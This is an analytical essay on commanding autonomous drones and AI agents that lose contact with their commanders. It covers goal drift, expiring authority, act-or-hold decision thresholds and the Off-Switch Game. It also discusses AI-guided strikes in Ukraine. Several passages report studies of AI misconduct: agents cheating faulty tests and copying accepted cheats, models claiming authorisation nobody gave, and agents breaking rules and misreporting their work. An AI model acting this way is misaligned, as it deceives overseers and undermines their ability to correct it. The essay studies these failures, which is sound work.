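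With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but at most 5 for two less capable models. But it did not always grow with ability. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix it if they did. The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. The table below gives results across all five models.

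| Who did the work | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Team with a designated safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a published safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

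The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, and every coder received it. It seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it did not lead anyone to test the whole. On its own, the document helped modestly in the sepsis task, and its effect varied across models. The safety lead was a coder responsible for the finished system, with permission to change anyone's work. Using both the document and the safety lead was the most reliable arrangement, although with Opus 4.6 the news recommender still scored 8 points below the single agent's. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

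The agents already knew both goals, so copying the commander's intent into every sub-mission, as drone designers could easily do, may not be enough to preserve it. At the river, one drone could be responsible for ensuring that a warning reaches the brigade. It would have authority to redirect the others, and a named successor would take over if the enemy shot it down. That authority would also give the drone more scope to exceed its orders.

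The experiment is a limited guide to drift because it used only Claude models and treated the single agent's balance between lives and cost as the right one. Someone more concerned with cost might disagree. But nobody chose the team's balance, which resulted from how the work was divided.

### Repeating the purpose and watching for drift

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Chen copied the rules back into the agent's context after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell from 30 percent to zero in the main test. Rules did not decay when they were in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many programs leave out of the summarising. A drone's designers could put the commander's intent there unedited. They may still need to repeat it often, since Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within three steps.

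A second agent can also watch the first. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In one example, an agent finds the actress it needs to answer a question and then runs three more searches on the same film. The paper's steering agent quickly judges at each step whether to intervene, and reasons at length only when it decides to.

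Without special training, the steering agent raised scores on seven sets of questions by only 1.8 points, and it made a team of five agents worse. After training, it added 6.7 points for single agents, intervening about once per task, and 5.3 points for the team. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain for single agents to 17.1 points. These were search tasks, where a wasted step does little harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about a military mission. A steering agent could run on the drone itself, without a radio, but a copy of the drone's own model might make the same mistakes.

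Neither remedy would have helped Onoda, though both might have helped Halsey. A machine that rereads its orders every hour will pursue an outdated purpose more faithfully, and a watcher that knows only the original purpose will steer it back whenever it starts to give up. Lacey's proposal has this weakness on a very large scale. His AI would reprogram itself throughout the fighting while the commander's intent guided every decision "for the war’s duration". If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire, somebody would have to tell every agent the enemy had cut off.

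### Authority that expires

A commander who may be unable to send a recall can give authority that expires on its own. The brigade commander could tell the river drone that its permission to watch the crossing expires at six in the morning unless he renews it. Computer networks use the same idea, called a lease, to keep a machine that crashes or loses its connection from holding a shared resource forever. The drone needs only a clock, which keeps running when the radio is jammed. If Onoda's orders had expired after a year, they would have ended in December 1945, about four months after Japan surrendered.

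Choosing the time limit is difficult. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each hour that the purpose becomes outdated. With four hours of authority, the drone would spend an average of about 44 minutes serving an outdated purpose, compared with about 12 minutes if it had two hours. But the purpose would still be current 81 percent of the time after two hours, compared with 66 percent after four, so the shorter limit more often stops a drone that the brigade still needs. Japan's generals would have had the same objection to a one-year limit, since they expected Onoda to hold out for three years or five.

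The commander can make the choice easier by letting different permissions expire at different times. Permission to fire might last twenty minutes, and permission to observe all night. This would suit the armed drone at the ford, because an outdated warning does much less harm than an outdated attack.

None of these experiments tested authority that expires. The researchers could easily add such a test to the stock-market simulation. They could permit a model to trade only through the twentieth quarter, then offer it an excellent bargain in the twenty-first and see whether it bought. In a weapon, ordinary software should also enforce the time limit, because some models break rules they have just read. The test would still show how hard a model tries to get around that software.

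### Deciding when the mission is over

Orders can also name an event that ends the mission, such as the last truck reaching the east bank. This stops the drone at the right moment if it can recognise the event. The goal-switching tests come closest to measuring that ability. In Menon and colleagues' version, models had to cut emissions first, notice for themselves when the fund had passed a set threshold, and then switch to profit. Most of the newer models noticed. But in the longest version, many of those that took over from GPT-4o mini put new money into the right shares and kept the wrong ones they had inherited. So an order should also specify what to undo. A drone that stops watching the road but leaves its relay transmitter on could still give the brigade away.

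The event must also be one the drone can observe directly. A camera above the road cannot show whether trucks have crossed a bridge several kilometres away, and economists warn that a contract term nobody can verify is of little use. The enemy might also stage the event by driving captured trucks over the river. A time limit avoids both problems, but it ends the mission whether or not the trucks have crossed. The brigade commander could use both and end the mission when the drone sees the last truck cross or at six o'clock, whichever comes first. If the trucks crossed unseen at half past three, the drone would guard an empty bank for two and a half hours, which is far less than Onoda's 29 years.

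## What a machine should do when contact is lost

An expiry time sets when a machine must give up its mission, but the machine also needs a rule for what to do before then if it can't carry out its orders or reach its commanders. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. If he is right, a machine's lost-link rule will be closer to its usual orders than to an emergency setting.

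### The evacuation example

Hepworth and colleagues built their case for commanding machines around a fictional mission in which a machine loses contact with its commander. A wounded soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy anti-aircraft weapons keep helicopters away, so the commander sends him to a field hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the middle one, which runs partly under trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, the commander's instruction is to "notify me with a recommendation".

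The vehicle slows down on the dry track to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. It then reaches a fallen tree, and going around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it has not got through, and queues another saying that it is in a dead zone and is "executing immediately". The commander receives the notice when the vehicle is partway around, and approves the detour.

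On an hour's drive, 7 percent is just over four minutes, about one minute more than the commander's figure. If this is added to the time lost to the dust, the total delay is 9 or 10 percent. A machine that judges each small departure separately could end up far outside what its commander intended.

Hepworth and colleagues call the detour disciplined initiative, and the order's wording supports them, because the commander asked for a report and a recommendation and did not tell the vehicle to wait for an answer. But they also describe the 5 percent as the allowable limit and the detour as originally unapproved. If the commander meant the 5 percent as a limit, the detour was overreach, although a very mild kind that most commanders would want. The commander could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence such as "If you cannot reach me, take any detour of up to 15 percent while he is stable."

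The design behind the story is more worrying than the detour, because the vehicle relaxes some of its limits when it loses contact. An enemy with a jammer could therefore loosen those limits at will. This hardly matters for a limit on travel time, but it would for a ban on opening fire. Commanders would need to specify which limits a machine may relax when the link fails and which it must keep.

Suppose instead that engineers had laid mines along the detour that morning and nobody had told the vehicle. The commander would have ordered it to stop, but the order would have arrived when the vehicle was already among the mines. Most readers would then call the detour reckless, which would be outcome bias again. Whether the decision was good depends on how likely approval seemed at the time and on what was at stake.

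### When to act and when to hold

Suppose an agent out of contact is considering an act nobody ordered, and estimates a probability p that its commander would approve. The act gains G if the commander would approve and loses L if not. G and L measure how much the act would help or harm the commander's purpose, not an officer's career. Holding, which may mean waiting, stopping or keeping to the old orders, is worth h.

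Acting yields pG − (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should act if

pG − (1 − p)L > h, which is the same as p > (L + h)/(G + L).

If holding is worth nothing, and the gain from acting with approval equals the loss from acting without it, the agent should act when it thinks its commanders would more likely approve than not. If the loss is ten times the gain, it needs to be about 91 percent sure they would approve.

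Holding can also do harm, in which case h is negative and the threshold falls. This helps explain the U.S. Army's preference for action. If officers' match rates of 34 to 53 percent are any guide to p, an officer with equal stakes who loses nothing by waiting should usually hold. But at 44 percent, acting becomes the better choice once waiting does harm equal to about an eighth of G. An army that expects hesitation to do harm can reasonably tell its officers to act even though they often misjudge what their commander wants.

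### What it is worth to be able to ask

With a working radio, the agent can act when the commander approves and hold when he does not. This yields pG + (1 − p)h on average, ignoring any delay. The value of asking is the difference between that and the better of the two choices the agent has without an answer. It comes to the smaller of two amounts:

(1 − p)(L + h) and p(G − h).

The first is the average loss avoided by preventing mistakes when the agent would otherwise have acted. The second is the average gain from opportunities the agent would have missed if it had held. The two are equal exactly at the threshold, so for given stakes an answer is worth most when the agent is nearly undecided.

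The table applies both formulas to four decisions, using invented stakes and an agent that is 90 percent sure of approval.

| Decision | G | L | h | Act if p exceeds | Value of asking at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour round the tree | 10 | 5 | −4 | 7% | 0.1 |
| Leave the assigned area to carry a warning home | 10 | 2 | 0 | 17% | 0.2 |
| Fire on vehicles at the ford | 10 | 100 | 0 | 91% | 9 |
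| Fire on them when holding may lose the trucks | 10 | 100 | −10 | 82% | 9 |

The evacuation vehicle might have regained contact by reversing down the track to where its radio last worked. It was right to press on, because with these stakes an answer would be worth almost nothing. An armed drone at the ford should go to much more trouble to regain contact, because an answer there is worth nearly as much as a successful attack. The two firing decisions differ only in how much would be lost by holding fire, yet the agent should hold fire in one and shoot in the other. A machine that overestimates the emergency can therefore wrongly decide to attack just as easily as one that overestimates its commander's approval.

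Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) derived the same kind of formula in *The Off-Switch Game*, which studies when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the act and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The person knows what the act is worth to her, but the robot has only probabilities for the possible values.

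If the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out good or bad. If there are only two possible outcomes and h is zero, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L, as in the calculation above.

The robot waits because the person's choice is evidence of what she wants. If lightning might hit the switch at random, the robot would have no such reason to leave the switch working. Jamming similarly removes that evidence. The person in the game permits the act by leaving the switch alone, but a drone that hears nothing because of jamming has received no permission, and its software should not treat silence as consent.

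People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. When the robot's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to the act's real value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

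So the robot gains more from waiting when it is unsure, and less when the person's choices have little to do with the act's value. A headquarters that has never seen the fallen tree may also give a poor answer, so the table's figures for asking are upper limits.

### Why overconfidence defeats the rule

The calculation can give the wrong answer if the agent's estimate of p is wrong. Suppose the drone at the ford puts p at 95 percent in situations where its commander would approve 60 percent of the time. The loss is ten times the gain and holding is worth nothing, so the threshold is 91 percent and the drone fires. On average it loses 3.4 times G, whereas holding would have lost nothing. Raising the threshold to 97 percent would stop this drone, but not one that put p at 99 percent.

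An overconfident agent also underestimates the value of asking. With equal stakes, an agent that puts p at 95 percent values an answer at 0.05G. If the true figure is 60 percent, the answer is worth 0.4G, eight times as much. The agent may therefore fail to ask while the radio still works. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar weakness in Anthropic's replays, where it usually said it had authorisation that nobody had given.

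Making the agent very unsure of everything doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident agent "will be ineffective", though an overconfident one "will be difficult to correct". In their simulations, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. They also found that keeping a robot willing to wait sacrificed more value when it had more actions to choose from.

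Having many options creates another problem. A machine that considers fifty possible acts and picks the one with the highest p will tend to pick one whose p it has overestimated. A lieutenant who thinks of two options is less likely to make this mistake than a machine that generates hundreds.

Overconfidence does little harm when the threshold is low. The evacuation vehicle should take the detour if p is above 7 percent, so it makes the same choice whether the right figure is 95 or 60 percent. A commander can let the machine use its own judgment for acts like this. For attacks, where the threshold is high and a mistake kills people, a fixed limit is safer than relying on the machine's confidence estimate.

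### Grouchy at Waterloo

Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy is the usual example of an officer who kept to his orders when he should have departed from them. On 17 June 1815, the day after beating the Prussians at Ligny, Napoleon sent Grouchy with about 33,000 men to pursue them and turned to fight Wellington himself. Late the next morning, Grouchy and his officers heard heavy gunfire from the direction of Waterloo. General Étienne Gérard urged him to march towards it, but Grouchy replied that his orders were to follow the Prussians, and continued to Wavre.

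Grouchy fought a Prussian rearguard at Wavre while most of the Prussian army marched to join Wellington at Waterloo, where its attack on Napoleon's flank helped decide the battle. Napoleon's headquarters had written to Grouchy at one o'clock, with a postscript telling him to come at once, but the letter did not reach him until late afternoon or evening.

Grouchy had good reason to doubt that Napoleon would want him to change direction. Another letter, written that morning, had ordered him to Wavre, and the one o'clock letter still approved of that march before its postscript called him back. He may have been right about p. His worse mistake was probably about h, because he treated keeping to his orders as the safe choice while the Prussians he was supposed to keep away from Napoleon were getting past him.

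Historians disagree about how much Grouchy's decision hurt Napoleon. Grouchy was more than 20 kilometres from the battle, with muddy roads and a river in between, and the Prussians could have blocked him. He might have arrived too late to save Napoleon. But he could not have known that at noon, so it is a poor defence of his decision.

### Return, wait, stop or continue

Open-source drone autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4 already let an operator choose in advance a simple response to a lost control signal. Depending on the software and the mission, the aircraft can fly back to its launch point, hover or circle, land where it is, or continue on its planned route. Ground vehicles can use the same four rules, and stopping is much easier for them.

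Each rule makes the same choice every time, whatever the values of p, G, L and h. A drone that returns may lead the enemy to its operator. One that waits uses up its battery, and one that lands may give the enemy a working aircraft. A drone that continues will behave like Grouchy. A fixed rule does let everyone nearby know what the machine will do, provided the machine follows it. In August 2010 an American Navy helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning as programmed, and it flew about 37 kilometres, into restricted airspace near Washington, before its operators regained control.

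According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade tested TerMIT ground robots with an AI navigation module on a 17-hour route during a combat mission in late August. Ukrainian troops use TerMITs to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. Off-road, the module looks for a usable path or the tracks of other vehicles. If it meets an obstacle, such as a fallen tree, it judges its size and nature without needing to identify it. A predefined algorithm then determines whether the robot can proceed and what it does if it can't.

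The robot can therefore deal with the tree, but it doesn't judge whether the commander would accept the delay, which was the problem in the story. Its maker, Tencore, is still working on making it able to keep driving without an operator, communications or GPS, and told Militarnyi that most of the missions customers ask for need this. The company also has equipment that unloads cargo automatically at the end of the route, but nobody has yet asked for the robot to do this on its own when communications are down. Customers seem more interested in a robot that can finish the journey than in one that decides what to do on arrival.

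### AI guidance in jammed parts of Ukraine

In the most common arrangement for Ukraine's attack drones, a pilot picks a target, and software keeps the drone on it for the last several hundred metres, where jamming often breaks the link. UNITED24 Media reported in May that the software can lock on to vehicles or people and continue the strike under heavy jamming. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes how longer-range drones navigate without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and other features on camera with stored satellite pictures.

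These drones are now common. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Hornet is an American-designed drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months up to early September, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

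Evidence on success is much thinner. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that the hit rates of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 percent. AI shouldn't be credited with the whole difference, because the figures come from different years and different drones, and "success" may mean reaching the area, hitting something or destroying it.

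Pilots disagree about the technology too. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), one said his unit could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. Another, whose unit had tested such systems, called them "raw, unfinished tech" in an undated Euromaidan Press article and said they performed badly against moving vehicles on rough ground. Both could be right, since a parked tank is easier to hit than a moving lorry.

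RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) counts 130 assessable strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. That month, Russia also lost more territory than it gained for the first time in years. The drones may deserve only part of the credit, because other things were happening in the war. Dividing the 130 strikes by the 10,000 Hornets would not give a hit rate, because the two counts cover different months and targets.

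Forces that still depend on a link have fared worse this autumn. In November, speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews who hunt Russian attack drones. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). The supplier's settings were enough to cause this without any enemy jamming. An interceptor that stops when it loses its link lets the attacking drone through, so stopping was very harmful here.

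### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The worst documented error so far involves a drone that apparently had no link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found no antenna in the wreckage for contact with an operator. They found a camera and a small Nvidia computer holding pictures of the terrain. Its code showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

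The experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, where it would choose its own final target, for instance propane tanks. It hit a wall, and the debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the journalists photographed the computers in two other drones from the campaign, not in this one. Still, the missing antennas and the lack of radio signals from a group of about six drones are hard to explain if someone was steering them.

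A person appears to have chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, so everyone there would have been in danger even if the drone had carried out its commander's intent perfectly. The software may have aimed badly, but it did not depart from that intent in any obvious way. The lack of a link added to the danger because nobody could call the drone off when people came into view.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. They were probably not the first such deaths in the war, since Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine has been testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, and that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with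 drones that use autonomous guidance.

### How far these drones are from inferring intent

The pilot judges whether the commander would approve of an attack when he chooses a tank as the target. Once the drone locks on, its software tries to hit the tank without estimating whether the commander would still approve. If an ambulance stops beside the tank after the link fails, a pilot who could still see the drone's video might turn it away. To make the same decision, the drone would need to recognise the ambulance and have information about how important destroying the tank was to its commander.

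According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. The Hornet may be an exception. Rozouvan cites a reference work that lists autonomous detection and engagement among its functions, but RSIS calls it semi-autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently chose its own target, but it seems to have done so by matching what it saw to kinds of object it had learned to recognise. A drone can choose targets this way without any information about why anyone wants them destroyed.

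Corbett's proposal for the Modern War Institute, in which a jammed drone searches for listed targets and then flies back to report, would require the machine to do slightly more, but it still relies on lists. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027. That may happen, but today's guidance systems are poor evidence that machines would make those decisions as their commanders wish. They better support the conclusion that an army can overcome a good deal of jamming while people still choose the targets.

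### Which rule suits which mission

No single lost-link rule suits every machine, because the risks of acting and holding differ so much between missions. The following choices are a reasonable starting point.

| Mission | Rule when contact is lost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software agent sorting intelligence reports | Stop and save its work | Waiting usually costs little |
| Supply vehicle | Leave the road, wait for a set time, then return | A late delivery usually matters less than a captured vehicle |
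| Casualty evacuation | Continue, with a generous allowance for detours | Waiting may kill the casualty |
| Reconnaissance drone | Return as soon as it has something urgent to report | Nobody can use a warning that stays on the drone |
| Attack on a target an operator has just chosen | Continue briefly, and break off if civilians appear or the target is lost | The approval is recent but can go out of date |
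| Attack on a target nobody has chosen | Do not fire | A mistake is irreversible, and the machine may overrate its chance of approval |
| Missile defence on an uncrewed ship | Continue against incoming missiles inside a fixed zone | Holding may lose the ship |

A commander would have to adjust these rules for each mission. If a platoon is about to run out of ammunition, its supply vehicle should probably keep going. The right rule can also change during a mission, since the evacuation vehicle has much less reason to hurry once it has delivered the soldier. A machine can also follow several rules in sequence. A reconnaissance drone might circle for two minutes in case the link returns, then fly towards the last place it had a signal, and return home only if that fails. To avoid leading the enemy to its operator, it could land at an agreed point some distance away.

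The machine's own judgment is most useful in the evacuation and reconnaissance missions, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes or loses a drone. The unarmed drone at the river should leave its area and return to deliver its warning, even if the commander's approval is far from certain.

An armed drone is the hardest case. If holding fire will lose the trucks, the calculation can favour firing at 82 percent confidence, but a drone that misjudges its own confidence could just as easily report 99 percent. The commander can reduce the problem before launch by authorising an attack on a particular column that scouts have already found, in a set area and for a set time. Otherwise, the drone should hold its fire, even though the brigade may lose its trucks.

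## Whether testing can replace trust and accountability

A brigade commander who sends a lieutenant to watch a road has usually trained with that lieutenant, and both know that the lieutenant may later have to explain his or her actions to an inquiry. The commander has neither assurance with the drone. Its makers can offer test results, which may cover far more situations than any lieutenant has faced in training. How much those results can make up for the lack of shared training and accountability depends on what the U.S. Army's principles require of a subordinate.

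### The seven principles, one by one

Bunker (2020) argued in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" use, because machines do not feel fear or camaraderie or understand honour. AUSA, the soldiers' association that published the paper, reports that he wanted "a full-on review" of how autonomous systems would fit the doctrine.

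Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper for a Croatian journal, explains Bunker's verdicts. Bunker gave competence and risk acceptance a "yes" because programmers can turn both into calculation. He gave shared understanding a "yes and no" because a machine can grasp the logic of a problem but not its morality. He also gave intent, orders and initiative a "yes and no". He thought machines could imitate these where a problem had a clear mathematical definition, but would decide much worse than people as the situation grew more complex. He gave trust a "no" because he saw it as an emotion that people build through shared experience.

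Some of this reasoning is dated. Viher's examples of machine success are chess, go and poker, and he names quantum computers and implants as possible turning points, but language models arrived instead. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four "yes and no" verdicts to "yes", left out competence, and kept the "no" on trust.

| Principle | 2020 verdict | 2026 verdict | Assessment for current models |
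|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not assessed | Yes, on tasks close to those tested |
| Mutual trust | No | No | No, but a commander can gain confidence in a machine |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | Partly: models often miss what nobody stated |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Mostly yes, if the order is complete |
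| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | Depends heavily on the model and its instructions |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Doubtful when the machine must estimate the risk itself |

"Yes and no" still seems the right answer on intent, but for a new reason. In the test of military planning briefs, models were much better at restating their orders than at inferring what the orders left out, so they are now limited by how much the commander left unsaid.

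Disciplined initiative combines initiative and discipline, and an agent can have one without the other. Current agents readily act without orders, but their discipline varies widely. When Lee and colleagues tested models under pressure to finish a job, one almost never broke written rules and another usually did, a difference that a single judgment about all machines would miss.

The "yes" on risk acceptance looks too generous. A poker program can calculate its odds because it knows the deck, but a drone has to estimate them. The Army wants subordinates to take estimated risks and avoid gambles, and a drone with overconfident estimates will take gambles that it has rated as sound risks.

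The "no" on trust is correct but matters less than it first appears. Mutual trust includes the subordinate's confidence that the commander will forgive an honest mistake, and a lieutenant who lacks this confidence may stop showing initiative. Designers can directly set how readily a machine acts, so an army loses little if the machine lacks this confidence. The army loses more if the machine's reports are unreliable, as they often were in Lee and colleagues' tests, because officers' trust depends on candour about what went wrong.

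Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence may be enough for their ambulance, "provided reliability and human oversight are maintained". But the ambulance made its most debatable decision in a dead zone, where nobody could oversee it.

*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of American troops who direct air strikes. The troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Experience may have increased their confidence, or units that liked drones may have used them more. Those drones had remote human pilots, so the survey is weak evidence about trust in a machine that has lost contact.

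### Who answers for the machine

An army can retrain, dismiss or imprison an officer who misuses authority. Nichols argues that accountability does not pass down a chain of AI agents along with the tasks, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander who fielded the agent therefore bears the share of responsibility that a lieutenant would have carried.

One objection is that a commander cannot fairly answer for what nobody could have foreseen. Hepworth and colleagues point out that human decisions always lie behind a machine's deployment, but tracing those decisions identifies who was involved in a death, not who could have prevented it.

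Existing law partly supports the objection. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if he knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The knowledge requirement protects him from punishment for crimes he could not have foreseen. The doctrine also fits machines poorly, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a machine cannot commit one.

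People can be held accountable for something without going to prison for it. Navies remove captains from command after collisions that happened while the captain was asleep, and many legal systems make the keeper of a tiger pay for the harm it does even if he took every precaution. The keeper is liable because he chose to keep a tiger, even though he could not foresee the particular attack. A commander who sends out a model knowing that it sometimes behaves unpredictably has made a comparable choice.

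The comparison fails if the commander had no real choice, for example because headquarters ordered the brigade to use a certified drone whose software nobody in the brigade may inspect. It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they could control. The commander should answer for sending the drone into conditions its certificate excludes, or for leaving an obvious limit out of its orders. The certifying officer should answer for skipping a test that would have exposed the flaw, and the company for hiding a defect it knew about. Some deaths will still happen even though everyone acted reasonably. In those cases, the army should compensate the families and ground every drone of that type until it understands the cause, without looking for somebody to punish.

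Nichols's plan already has some of this structure. Certifying officials from the services would test a modified model against its missions before releasing it to a unit, and a technical officer in the unit would test it again if the commander retrained it. However, Nichols treats retraining as the commander's risk, which is reasonable only if the commander can refuse a model they doubt.

The burden grows with the number of agents. Suppose a unit runs 1,000 agents that each complete 100 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 ends in an error serious enough to investigate. The commander would face ten investigations a day. If each one could end a career, few officers would accept the command, and those who did would have a strong motive to hide errors.

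Asking officers to approve each task would not solve the problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that proposes new assignments for units faster than its supervisors can consider them. Approval rates rise when the proposals get better, but also when officers stop reading them. The paper suggests recording how often officers reject a proposal and why. An officer who had two seconds to approve an attack should not take all the blame for it just because his name is in the log.

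### When copies fail together

If each of 100 officers independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a situation, ten will get it wrong on average, and the chance that a majority will is less than one in a trillion trillion. If 100 drones run copies of one model that also errs 10 percent of the time, and the copies always err together, the average is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 get it wrong.

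Whether this is worse depends on the mission. If the brigade needs most of its scouts to recognise an attack, the officers are far safer. If a single wrong shot would be a catastrophe, the copies are safer, because the chance of at least one error is 10 percent for the copies and 99.997 percent for the officers. In that 10 percent of cases, though, the copies could destroy a hundred vehicles full of refugees.

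Shared errors also weaken a common safeguard, having several machines vote. If three independent judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. Three identical copies make the same errors, so their majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time.

Real groups fall between these extremes. Officers share doctrine and read the same messages, so they can make the same mistake, as Nimitz and Kinkaid did when both misread Halsey's message about Task Force 34. Copies of a model can also differ, because models choose their words partly at random and each drone sees different things. If half of a model's errors come from a shared flaw and the rest are independent, a vote of three copies is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, because voting removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

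Richard and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers so that a fleet does not depend on one or two underlying models. This should help, though different companies' models may share training data and therefore some mistakes. Using several suppliers would also give the army more systems to test.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a fault from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade agents from writing code to fool a test and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

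Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier submissions, each labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, before agents had anyone to copy, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The sentence was true and did not cancel the rule against cheating, but the agents seem to have learned from it that the system would accept code produced by cheating. A commander could have a similar effect by telling drones that headquarters counts a patrol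 as complete once it receives a report in the right format.

Rejecting cheats did not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated. They may have seen the cheat as a useful method regardless of its label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents were more effective, but mainly when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the system had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if it had already accepted it.

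In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, however, every agent in the networks obeyed the rule. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5 separately, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The study covers only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows whether drones would pick up bad habits in the same way. Even so, an army that certified gpt-5.6-luna after solo trials would have expected one cheat in fourteen, when nearly the whole team could have cheated. Jamming could make this worse if drones can still message one another while headquarters cannot send a correction.

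Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Replacing an agent between missions may therefore remove much of the tendency to cheat that it picked up, provided the notes do not pass it on.

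### What testing can do that officer training cannot

An army can test a machine far more than it can test any officer, which is the machine's great advantage. If a lieutenant completes 30 exercises without a serious error, the true error rate could still be up to about 10 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence level. If a drone completes 3,000 varied simulations without one, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. Unlike the lieutenant's record, the drone's result also applies to every other drone that runs the same software in the same configuration.

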